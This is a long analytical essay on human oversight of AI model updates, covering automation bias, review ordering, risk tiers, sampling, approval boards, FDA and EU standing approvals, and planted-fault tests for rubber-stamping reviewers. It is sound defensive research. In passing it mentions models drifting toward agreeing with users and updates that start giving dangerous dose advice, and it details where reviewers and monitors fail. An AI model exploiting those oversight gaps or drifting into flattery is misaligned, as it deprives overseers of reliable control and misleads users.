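Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said it was incorrect that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but would not elaborate. It added that patients had already received the care, so a refusal only affected who paid. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and that reviewing each by hand would be inefficient.

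Muney's defence deserves some weight, because if the list was medically sound, a doctor who read every file might have refused most of the same claims. The records show how little time the doctors spent, but not how many refusals were wrong. ProPublica describes one wrong refusal, in which Cigna would not pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. Cigna said the test was "not medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

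Few patients persist that long. Cigna expected only 5% to appeal, so it would have learned little about its mistakes even if many refusals were wrong. A chatbot developer would learn even less, because users who get a slightly worse answer after an update have nothing to appeal and may not notice.

Each month, the company's doctors received a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled. Speed targets also applied to work that needed judgement. A later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, a campaigning group of doctors, describes dashboards with a handling time of four minutes for deciding in advance whether to cover an expensive treatment. A doctor named Day recalled colleagues protesting that they couldn't do these cases well in that time. If an organisation tracks how quickly people approve updates but has no equally visible measure of what they catch, they will probably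 conclude that speed is what matters.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

Cigna's doctors had hardly any time, but a reviewer with plenty of time may also fail to question a machine's recommendation. This tendency, called automation bias, is one of several related habits that Mitchell and colleagues describe. People tend to use shortcuts when they have a lot to process, and accepting a recommendation is a convenient one. They are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, which is called anchoring.

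The way a recommendation is written can strengthen the effect. Naito notes that people tend to believe text that is easy to read. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies finding that users also mistake the mere presence of citations for a sign of accuracy.

Adding an explanation to a recommendation has often failed to reduce automation bias. Labelling text as AI-generated makes people more sceptical of true and false statements alike. In signal detection terms, the label seems to lower the criterion for suspicion without improving sensitivity, so a reviewer who sees it on summaries may query more of them without getting better at picking out the wrong ones.

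Experience only partly protects reviewers from relying too much on AI. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts do so too, especially slightly outside their own field. Experienced programmers supervising coding agents have assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct because it passed its tests. Reviewers of model updates would often be working outside their field, since a single update may affect answers about tax, medicine and programming.

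Reviewers who rely on machine recommendations may also gradually lose their skills. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less practice its human supervisor gets, even though the supervisor is still supposed to step in when something unusual goes wrong. A reviewer who has read only machine-written summaries for a year may no longer know how to investigate an update without one.

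Uncritical agreement with a machine's recommendations can also make its later recommendations worse. Meta uses its moderators' decisions to train the software that detects violations. If moderators mostly copied the software's suggestions, its mistakes would enter the training data labelled as human judgements. A developer that used past approvals to train an automatic update checker would run the same risk.

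Agreeing with a machine can be the right decision. If a machine is right about 95% of updates and a person working alone is right about 80%, the person would do better to accept every recommendation than to ignore them all. Automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong and the person would otherwise have noticed. An organisation has to look at those cases separately to find out how serious the problem is, because overall agreement with the machine is a poor measure of it.

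### A summary marked "no regressions"

Suppose a reviewer opens a proposed update and first sees a machine-written summary headed "no regressions". In software, a regression is something that worked before a change but not after it. The heading probably means that no score on a fixed set of tests fell by more than a set amount, though it sounds like a statement about the whole model.

Both the test set and the size of the permitted fall can hide a problem. If the update was trained on conversations about medication and the test set contains no questions about medication, the summary can be accurate even though the model has started to recommend dangerous doses. The updates that Usama and Qadir studied changed many individual answers outside the intended area, while average accuracy there hardly moved. A system that only flagged falls of two points or more could have reported "no regressions"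 for these updates.

A reviewer who reads the heading first is likely to treat everything below it as confirmation. Without the heading, the reviewer has to decide what the table of results means, and is more likely to ask why it has no row for medication. This prediction is based on research on anchoring, and nobody appears to have tested it on summaries of model updates.

The summary would be more useful if it began with what the system had and had not tested. It could then list the largest improvements and regressions, followed by a few questions that the old and new checkpoints answer differently. An improvement can also indicate a problem, for example if users rate the model much more highly because it has begun to agree with everything they say. The system could show its overall verdict only after the reviewer has recorded their own.

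Putting reviewers' names on approvals might encourage them to check more carefully, but the Cigna case suggests that a name is not enough. The letter refusing Van Terheyden's claim carried Dopke's signature, and she had refused roughly 60,000 other claims that month. Naito mentions the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having no real control over it. Accountability can improve a review only if the reviewer has the time to examine the update and the authority to delay it.

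### Three orders of work

An organisation that has both a human reviewer and an automatic screen must decide when the person reviews an update. The person could judge each update before or after seeing the screen's result. Alternatively, two different automatic screens could check every update, and the person would review only those on which the results differ.

An invented example shows the drawbacks of each arrangement. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 updates are bad. Each screen catches 80% of the bad updates and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. The person catches 50% of the bad updates and wrongly flags 7% of the good ones. For now, assume that the screens and the person all make their mistakes independently of one another.

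| Arrangement | Updates the person reads | Bad updates stopped (of 20) | Good updates held (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, no person | 0 | 16 | 98 |
| Person judges first, and a flag from either holds the update | 1,000 | 18 | 160 |
| Person sees the verdict first and always accepts it | up to 1,000 | 16 | 98 |
| Two screens, and the person settles disagreements | 183 | 16 | 22 |

Judging first stops the most bad updates, because the person has a real chance to catch the four that the screen missed, but it also takes the most time. At 20 minutes per update, the person would spend 333 hours reading to stop two more bad updates, and would also hold up 62 more good ones.

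When the reviewer sees the verdict first, the result depends on how often they resist it. The table shows the worst case, in which the organisation pays for a reviewer and gets the same result as the screen alone. A fully independent reviewer would match the row above. Real reviewers would presumably fall in between, but the organisation couldn't tell where from the approvals, because considered and automatic approvals look the same.

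Referring only disagreements to the person cuts their reading by more than four-fifths, which gives them over five times as long for each update. In this example, the arrangement stops no more bad updates than one screen does, but it holds up far fewer good ones. If the extra time raised the person's hit rate on these cases from 50% to 80%, the arrangement would stop about 18 bad updates, as many as judging first. The time might not help that much, because updates on which two screens disagree are probably harder than average.

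Assuming that errors are independent makes every arrangement that combines judgements look better than it is. Anthropic's testers, for example, did particularly badly on the commands that its classifier missed. Two screens built from similar language models and run on the same tests would share even more of their errors. If both passed a bad update, the person would never see it, so sending the person only the updates on which the screens disagree is risky for faults that no one has designed a test for.

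Judging first also gives the organisation a record of what the reviewer thought before the machine influenced them, a practical advantage that the table omits. The organisation can use this record to measure how good reviewers are on their own, how often they change their minds, and whether those changes tend to be improvements. This only works if the first judgement is real. A reviewer who knows that a verdict is coming may type "looks fine" just to reveal it, so the form should ask for something specific, such as the change in behaviour that worries them most.

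For an update that could do serious harm, it seems best to have the person judge before seeing the machine's verdict. When there are many routine updates and the automated screens have a good record, referring disagreements to the person makes better use of their time. Showing the verdict first is hard to recommend in either case, although it is the easiest option to build and probably what most approval interfaces would do by default.

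### When the screen is better than the person

Machines already clearly outperform people in some tasks. Anthropic's classifier stopped 89% of the planted commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. In early tests, Meta's newer moderation systems found twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human teams and made over 60% fewer errors, according to a summary by daily.dev. Both companies wanted to replace manual review, and the summary doesn't include how much time Meta's human teams had. Even so, a human reviewer isn't automatically the safer choice. If an organisation's reviewers have ten seconds for each update, even a mediocre automatic screen may well outperform them.

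As with permission prompts, human reviewers add the most when they have relevant knowledge that the machine lacks. A pharmacist on the review team, for example, may see at once that a new answer about dosage is dangerous even though no test covers it.

A person can also decide questions that better measurement would not settle. Suppose an update makes a model more helpful to people who ask about their medicines but easier to misuse. Tests can estimate both effects, but somebody has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable and take responsibility for that decision. Meta likewise plans to keep human experts in charge of high-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

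People can also check the automatic screen itself. Before Meta fully launches a new detection system, it runs the system in a mode that only records what it would have done, and human reviewers assess those decisions on current content. After the launch, the company audits random samples and investigates if the number of successful appeals looks abnormal. A developer could test an automatic update checker in a similar way by having it judge several months of updates while people still make the decisions.

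The reviewers would need a lot of time for each update during those months, because the developer would measure the checker against their judgements. If they approved updates as quickly as content moderators work through a queue, the developer would only learn how well the checker agreed with reviewers who had barely examined the updates.

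## Choosing which updates a person reviews: risk tiers, samples and standing approvals

Giving reviewers more time for each update usually means showing them fewer updates. An organisation can have people review the updates that look riskiest, review a random sample, or approve a whole class of changes in advance. It can also combine these methods. The evidence on these methods comes from simulations and from ordinary software changes, so applying it to model updates is an inference.

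### A reviewer with a limited capacity

Sending fewer requests to a person can make a system safer, at least in the simulation that Emre Turan describes in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A language model gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the system escalates the rest, meaning that it sends them to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, which is the chance that they stop a dangerous action, depends on how many they have already reviewed:

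r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, l − C))

In this formula, l is the number of reviews done and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can do before their attention starts to slip. Each review beyond C lowers the share of dangerous actions they stop by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

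Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of them dangerous by Turan's own labels, and looked for the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything let through about 12 more of the 83 dangerous actions than escalating 64% did.

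This result follows from the curve Turan assumed, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too low, and they are of little use for finding the best escalation rate for real people.

In this model, an extra review does harm only when it comes before a high-risk update in the queue. Suppose a reviewer with a capacity of 25 gets 60 updates in a day, 20 of them high-risk. If those 20 come first, the reviewer examines all of them at full reliability. If they come last, reliability drops from 68% on the first to 30% on the last, and the reviewer would catch about half of their faults. Sorting the queue may therefore matter more than choosing the right threshold. A developer can sort corrections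 to stored memory or updates to separate models, but not a series of checkpoints that each build on the one before.

The simulation has no rest periods either. If attention recovers overnight, the same reviewer could handle all 125 actions at 25 a day and miss nothing. Another reason to cap daily requests is that anyone able to increase their volume could exploit a reviewer's limited capacity.

### Assigning cases to people who tire

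Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem under the name "learning to defer". A program either decides a case itself or passes it to a person, depending on which is more likely to be right. Most of these methods assume that the person's accuracy never changes.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their method, FALCON, uses the number of cases a person has already handled to decide whether to pass on another, and keeps the total within set limits. They tested it on simulated experts whose accuracy rises to a peak and then declines. On slides of colon tissue, for example, accuracy started at 80–90%, peaked at 90–100% and could fall to 60–70%. FALCON beat four older methods on all four image collections, whatever share of the cases the machine handled.

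FALCON was trained on experts whose fatigue followed the same kind of curve, so its success doesn't show that it would work with real people. In a study by Andersson and colleagues, Swedish nurses rated calls almost the same way after 6.5 hours of work, so a system that assumed a steep decline would have taken calls away from them unnecessarily.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a program that estimates a person's current reliability from whether their recent answers were right, without assuming that reliability follows a particular curve. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The late-morning readers raised more false alarms, which is the opposite of rubber-stamping, so a system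 designed on the assumption that tired people approve too much would have been wrong about them.

This method depends on finding out fairly soon whether the person was right. Mou and colleagues also tested it with late, noisy and missing feedback, though again with simulated experts. People who approve model updates may never learn about their mistakes, so a developer would have to include some updates with known faults to create a record of reviewers' accuracy.

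*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) treats capacity as a fixed number of cases per person. Its method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each team member is to be right about each case, then assigns all the cases together to minimize the total cost of mistakes. With teams of nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced that cost by 8.4% on average. The method doesn't account for fatigue and assumes that analysts give their last case as much attention as their first.

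Assigning cases together, rather than one at a time, matters when one person is the best at everything. Suppose a pharmacist would catch 80% of faults in a medical update and 70% in a coding update, while an engineer would catch 20% and 60%. Each has time for one update, and both updates are faulty. The two reviewers catch 1.4 faults on average if the pharmacist takes the medical update, but only 0.9 if she takes the coding update. Assigning cases together is probably the most useful idea in these papers for a small review team, because it requires only rough knowledge of who is good at what and a limit on each person's hours.

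### Sorting updates into risk tiers

Many organisations could sort updates into risk tiers, each with its own level of review, even though few will calculate a reliability curve for each reviewer. *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from Google Cloud's DORA research programme on software delivery, warns against giving all changes the same review, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the changes that need it most.

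Banks and insurers already use such labels. *Implementing technology change*, by the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analyses more than a million changes that financial firms made to their computer systems in 2019. Changes that firms had labelled "major" caused an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes, so the label picked out riskier ones. But major changes caused only about 2,600 of the nearly 13,800 incidents. A firm that reviewed only its major changes would have examined about 7% of all changes and could not have prevented four-fifths of the incidents, though the ones it did prevent might have been the most serious.

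People also have a reason to choose whichever label means less work. Emergency changes get a faster review, and they made up 3–5% of changes overall but almost 20% at some firms. The FCA links high rates to old computer systems, so convenience may not be the explanation. Still, it seems wise for someone outside the team proposing an update to decide its tier.

It makes sense to base an update's risk tier on how the new checkpoint behaves in tests, how many people will use it, and how easily the developer can undo the change. The size of the change and the subject of the training data are more obvious signs of risk, but they are poor guides. An edit to 0.016% of a model's weights can greatly change its score on a mathematics test, and most of the changed answers in Usama and Qadir's study fell outside the subject that the update was meant to affect. The table shows one possible scheme.

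| Tier | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A correction to one customer's stored memory | Automatic tests, plus a random sample for a person |
| Middle | A routine weight update with ordinary test results | Automatic tests against limits that a person set in advance |
| High | An update that changes medical answers or refusals, or uses a new reward | A person examines it before seeing any machine verdict |

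For the low tier, a developer might prefer to release first and reverse the change if it causes trouble.

A scheme like this depends on how well a program assigns the tiers. The scorer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* had to escalate nearly every safe action to avoid automatically approving any dangerous one. Most of the test actions were deliberately hard, so an ordinary mix would probably be easier. There was also no agreed standard for which actions were safe. When Turan had a language model label the 125 actions, it marked 45 as safe in the role of a cautious reviewer and 87 in the role of a pragmatic one. An organisation has to settle such disagreements among its staff before it can judge whether a tier is right.

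### Reading a random sample

A dangerous update that looks ordinary will end up in the wrong tier. Random sampling gives reviewers some chance of finding it, because the selection doesn't depend on how risky an update looks.

Suppose a share p of an update's training examples are bad, and the reviewer's hit rate is h. For a single example drawn at random, the chance that it is bad and the reviewer catches it is p·h. The chance that this doesn't happen is 1 − p·h, and the chance that it doesn't happen in any of n examples is (1 − p·h)^n. The reviewer therefore catches at least one bad example with probability:

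1 − (1 − p·h)^n

| Share of examples that are bad | Hit rate | Chance of catching at least one in 100 | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 55% | about 370 |
| 1% | 13.6% | 13% | about 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 8% | about 3,700 |

The 13.6% is the hit rate of Anthropic's testers, used here only to illustrate the effect of a poor hit rate. If each example is a coding session that takes five minutes to read, 100 would take just over eight hours, or about a working day, and 3,700 would take more than 300 hours.

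The formula doesn't include the total number of examples, so as long as the sample is a small part of the whole, reading 100 sessions is about as informative for a million sessions as for 8,000. Sampling works well for widespread faults. If 10% of sessions teach the model to give in when users argue, a reviewer who notices the problem in 80% of the faulty sessions they read will almost certainly catch at least one in a sample of 100.

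A small random sample can easily miss rare faults. If 0.1% of 8,000 sessions are bad, a sample of 100 will contain none of the eight bad sessions about nine times out of ten, and reading it more carefully won't help when that happens. Some rare faults do little damage, but a single session could contain a customer's password that the model later repeats. An automatic search for passwords would be far more useful in that case than a person reading sessions at random.

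A reviewer who roughly knows where faults occur can sample more heavily there. Suppose all eight bad sessions are among 400 about medication. Reading 100 sessions from that group raises the chance of catching at least one from 8% to about 80%. The other 7,600 sessions then go unread, so it makes sense to keep part of the reading time for a sample of all sessions.

A flag from the reviewer is only the start of an investigation. If 1% of sessions are bad and the false alarm rate is 7%, a reviewer who reads 100 sessions would correctly flag about one and wrongly flag about seven. Even when a flag is correct, one bad session is rarely enough reason to reject an update built from thousands.

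The formula also assumes that a person can recognise a bad example when they read it. In the dataset that made a model favour Ronald Reagan, apparently no example looked suspicious, so h was close to zero and a larger sample would not have helped. For faults like that, the reviewer should read a random sample of the new checkpoint's answers instead. The same formula applies, with p as the share of bad answers.

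Reviewers can also sample whole updates, mainly to check the tiers. If a person thoroughly examines one low-tier update in ten and catches half of the faulty ones they examine, they will stop only 5% of the bad updates in that tier, but they will learn roughly how common bad updates are. If they examine 100 and find no faults, up to about 6% of the tier could still be bad, at 95% confidence, because they miss half of the faulty updates they examine.

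### Batches and second readers

Combining updates dilutes a fault that appears on only one day. Suppose 1% of Tuesday's examples are bad and the rest of the week's are fine. In a weekly batch of seven equal days, about 0.14% of the examples are bad. A reviewer who spots 80% of the bad examples they read has an 11% chance of catching at least one in 100 examples from the batch, compared with 55% in 100 of Tuesday's.

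But reading 100 examples every day takes seven times as long as reading 100 once a week. If the reviewer used that time to read 700 examples from the weekly batch, the chance of detection would be back to 55%. For the same total reading time, batching doesn't change the chance of detection, provided that the fault could have occurred on any day. Batching does give the reviewer uninterrupted time and a chance to see a pattern across several days' updates before any of them affects users.

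The benefits of reviewing updates in batches may not extend to releasing them in batches. The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failed changes. A developer could have a person read a week's material in one sitting but still apply the daily updates separately.

An organisation with two reviewers has to decide whether they read the same examples or different ones. If they read the same ones and make their mistakes independently, their joint hit rate is 1 − (1 − h)², where h is each reviewer's hit rate. Two people who each catch 80% of bad examples together catch 96%. The table shows the reviewers' chance of catching at least one bad example when 1% are bad.

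| Arrangement | Each catches 80% | Each catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads 100 | 55% | 13% |
| Two people read the same 100 | 62% | 22% |
| Two people each read a different 100 | 80% | 24% |

Reviewers are more likely to find a fault when they read separate samples, because a second reading is wasted if the first reader has already caught the fault. Real reviewers also tend to miss the same things, which makes reading the same examples even less useful than the table suggests. But only overlapping samples show how often reviewers disagree. A small overlap, perhaps ten examples in every hundred, would be enough to show that one reviewer is missing a lot.

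The calculation changes when the decision is about a whole update and both people must examine it. If each wrongly flags 7% of good updates and either can hold an update, about 13.5% of good updates will be held. To avoid anchoring, the second reader should record a judgement before seeing the first reader's. Earlier research on visual search found mixed results from adding a second reader, so the extra hours may be better spent giving one person more time.

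### What change-approval boards achieve

Companies often send important software changes to a change advisory board, a committee that approves them before release. Its members usually come from outside the team that wrote the change, so the board resembles a central committee for approving model updates.

DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), an annual survey of people who work in software, found no evidence that formal approval by a review board or senior manager is associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents whose organisations required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. More approvals were also associated with larger, less frequent releases and more failures. DORA recommends review by a colleague on the same team, together with automated tests.

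A survey can't show that the boards caused the poor performance. Organisations often add approvals after something has gone wrong, as DORA points out, so failures may have led to the boards. Some respondents may also have worked in heavily regulated industries with older systems.

The FCA's records, which depend less on opinion, show that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some didn't reject a single one in 2019. Teams may have withdrawn or repaired weak proposals before the meeting, so a high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping. But major changes failed more than twice as often as changes in general. People in the industry blamed their complexity, and nobody knows how many would have failed without the boards. The FCA suggests that many boards work more like flight control, coordinating changes so they don't collide.

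The same review also supports formal governance, finding that firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year had fewer incidents than firms with newer arrangements. The two findings are compatible if good governance consists mainly of clear rules, planning and testing, and a committee's vote on each change adds little. Firms with stable arrangements may also be better run in general.

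DORA would keep the boards but give them different work, such as improving the release process and deciding difficult trade-offs between speed and risk. Automated limits could then apply to individual changes. In one of DORA's examples, the system blocks any change that would raise computing costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. A board for model updates could similarly decide how much accuracy the developer may give up for a faster model, and the system could enforce that limit.

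### Permission in advance: the FDA and the EU

A standing approval permits a defined class of changes in advance, within stated limits. A person reviews the class and the limits once, and an automatic system checks that each update stays within them. Claude Code users nearly always approve single commands but often send back plans, and deciding on a standing approval is more like reviewing a plan.

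The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows something similar for medical devices. A company that makes software for finding tumours on scans can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the product. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

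A tumour detector has one narrow task, so its maker can say in advance what will change and how to measure success. A general chatbot that learns from its users could change in far more ways. Its developer could write a useful plan for one part of its behaviour, such as the accuracy of its tax answers, but could hardly write one that covers all of it.

The European Union's AI Act has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat it after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation (Article 43(4), in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*). The European Commission's *Recital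 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered them.

It isn't clear how a provider can determine in advance what a system will learn from people who haven't used it yet. The provider could specify the method of learning, the tests and the permitted range of each score, but not the content of each update. The wording of Article 43(4) doesn't make clear whether that is enough. For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a standing approval under the Act may not mean that an outsider has examined the limits.

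Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system, and must stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. Article 14 requires this confirmation for decisions made with the system, but it doesn't require a person to approve each update.

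These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Most coding assistants and general chatbots are not high-risk systems, so a developer that updates one every few hours would have to set its own limits.

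### When small permitted changes add up

One objection to standing approvals is that many small permitted updates may add up to a change that nobody would have approved. Alerts that respond only to large changes have the same problem. Suppose each permitted update moves a test score by one point. After 50 updates, the score will typically be about seven points from where it started if the direction of each move is random, and 50 points away if every move is in the same direction.

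Learning from users is more likely to move a model steadily in one direction than at random, because the same reward applies every time. Cursor's model drifted towards asking clarifying questions this way, and each step might have stayed within a limit on single updates.

Small changes are also hard to measure. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, its measured rate on a random set of 1,000 such requests will typically be off by about 0.7 points through chance. A real drop of 0.3 points from one update would be too small to distinguish from that error, but the 3-point drop after ten such updates would be detectable. This is another reason to compare each new checkpoint with the last one that a person examined thoroughly.

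A standing approval for a coding assistant could include terms like these:

- It covers weight updates that use the same reward and the same kinds of user feedback as before.
- No test score may fall more than one point below the previous checkpoint, or more than two points below the last one that a person examined thoroughly.
- The approval expires after 30 updates or four weeks, whichever comes first.
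- If an update breaks a limit, the old checkpoint stays in service until a person has decided.

The numbers are invented, and a developer would have to adjust them to the precision of its tests. If the limits are too tight, random variation will send reviewers a stream of harmless updates, which is the problem the standing approval was supposed to solve. If they are too loose, the approval will allow almost anything, like the rules many Claude Code users wrote to stop permission prompts.

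The limits on total change have a weakness, because each time a person renews the approval, the current checkpoint becomes the new standard of comparison. A model could lose two points in every four-week period and be 12 points worse after six renewals, all approved by a person. The reviewer should also see a comparison with the original checkpoint, or with the last one that the organisation assessed from scratch.

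The main reason to give a standing approval an expiry date is that limits on test scores can't detect a change in something the tests don't measure, however large that change has become. When the approval expires, a person must examine the model even if every score looks fine, preferably by reading a random sample of its answers next to those of the original model.

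## Testing whether approvals are still reviews

Even with short batches, enough time and a sensible selection of updates, reviewers may approve updates without examining them. Their approval rate alone can't show whether they are doing this. If 1% of updates are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% on average, and a rubber-stamper approves 100%. But a perfect reviewer who sees 100 updates has a 37% chance of getting no bad ones, and would then approve them all too. Someone who rejects 1% of updates at random, without reading any, has the same average approval rate as the perfect reviewer.

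### Signs in the review records

Decision times can show that a review didn't happen, but they can't show that one did. Reading 2,400 words of required material takes about ten minutes at 240 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves after 40 seconds hasn't read it, unless they saw it earlier in a meeting or another document. A reviewer who approves after twelve minutes may have left the window open without reading the material.

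Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose software that would track how AI researchers divide their working time, including the time they spend reviewing AI output. They point out that the software could not capture mental effort. Staff who know they are being timed could also leave the timer running while they do something else.

Reviewers may get faster over the months because they are getting better at the job, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people also speed up when they are used to finding nothing. Checking whether a reviewer's decision time varies with the material is more informative. Someone who spends 90 seconds on every update, whether the report is two pages or twenty, is probably not reading it.

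The share of silent approvals is easy to calculate but can hide a change in volume. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share stayed at about half while the number per reviewer roughly doubled. In the open-source projects that Bodkin and colleagues examined, people commented on particular lines in 3–7% of requests from the busiest accounts, compared with 20–26% of other requests. To find out whether silent reviewers have read the material, an organisation could ask them to name the largest regression and explain why it is acceptable, then check a sample of the answers.

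Agreement between independent reviewers can be even more misleading, because two people who approve everything always agree. Suppose 2% of updates are bad, and two careful reviewers each catch half of the bad ones and wrongly flag 7% of the good ones. If they make their mistakes independently, they will agree on only about 86% of updates, so an organisation that rewarded agreement would favour reviewers who approve everything.

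Comparing the confirmed faults that each reviewer finds is a better use of a second reviewer. If the first reviewer finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the second has found half of the first one's faults. If the second reviewer also found half of all the faults, there were about 20. Together they found 16, so they probably missed about 4. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because both reviewers tend to find the easy faults and miss the difficult ones.

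### Faults found after approval

Problems that surface after an approval are the most direct evidence of a poor review, but they may take months to appear. Chan and colleagues propose collecting them systematically in "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". For a random selection of AI-generated work, such as code or analyses of experiments, a company would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It would also record each defect, its severity, and whether somebody found it during review, before release or afterwards. The company could then compare defect rates and time to discovery across different levels of review.

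Chan and colleagues rate this as one of the most laborious of their 14 metrics. People disagree about what counts as a defect, and later checks miss some defects. A fall in reported defects may also mean that fewer people are looking for them.

Comparing levels of review can also mislead, because organisations tend to send their riskiest updates for the most thorough review. Suppose 10% of high-risk updates are faulty and careful review stops half of those, while 2% of low-risk updates are faulty and a quick glance stops none. About 5% of the carefully reviewed updates that go out will be faulty, compared with 2% of the others, so careful review will appear to cause faults. Choosing some updates at random within each risk tier for a more thorough review solves this problem.

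### Planted faults in airport screening

An organisation can measure what share of bad updates reviewers catch by planting faults, which are known bad items that it puts into the review stream and blocks from taking effect. None of these records can show that share, because nobody knows how many bad updates there were.

Airports have tested screeners this way for decades with threat image projection. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it planted one. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image, and if it didn't, staff inspect the bag. Many countries require the technique, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The US Transportation Security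 Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* presents it as both a test and a way to keep officers attentive.

The evidence that planted images work as a test is fairly good. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which auditors tried to bring real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

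However, screeners found 79% of the auditors' items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. The difference depends partly on how hard the auditors made their tests. Still, a screener who catches 90% of planted images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats, and the same is likely to be true of reviewers tested with planted updates.

There is less evidence that planting threats makes screeners better at finding real ones. The hit rate on planted images rose at the airport in Buser's study, but screeners may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. The study also had no comparison group of screeners who worked without planted images.

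In laboratory searches, Becker and colleagues improved detection by planting known targets, and they attribute the gain to people's belief that targets had become more common, not to the feedback. If so, the gain may be smaller where plants are rare, as at Buser's airport, where only 2.9% of bags contained one. Of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen. If only a few per cent of an organisation's items are plants, it should therefore treat them as a measurement and not count on them to make reviewers more alert.

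### How many plants are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults. Their measured hit rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for their true rate on such faults runs from about 67% to 89%.

Detecting a decline takes more plants than most people would guess, because chance affects both measurements. The table shows how many plants an organisation needs in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, if it accepts a 5% risk of detecting a change when there is none.

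| Fall in the hit rate | Plants needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 80% to 40% | about 23 |
| From 80% to 60% | about 82 |
| From 80% to 70% | about 290 |

With 50 plants in each period, the organisation would detect a fall from 80% to 60% only about six times in ten.

If 3% of items are plants, a reviewer has to go through about 2,700 items to see 82 plants. That would take more than seven years at one whole update a day, but about nine weeks at 60 training examples a day. Most plants will therefore have to be single training examples or single answers from the new checkpoint, with an occasional faulty update to test the final decision.

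Comparing individual reviewers takes even more plants. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners, not from chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. On average, that took 214 planted images per screener in half a year, while 0.7 took 125. If r is the current reliability, using k times as many plants raises it to:

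k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If 125 plants give a reliability of 0.7, doubling them to 250 therefore raises it to about 0.82. A reliable score also takes more plants when the plants are too easy. To reach 0.7, the airport needed 93 images per screener in the first half-year but 189 in the last, when most screeners did so well that their scores barely differed. A team of three or four model-update reviewers is unlikely to see enough plants to score each person fairly, so it should use the results to judge the review process as a whole.

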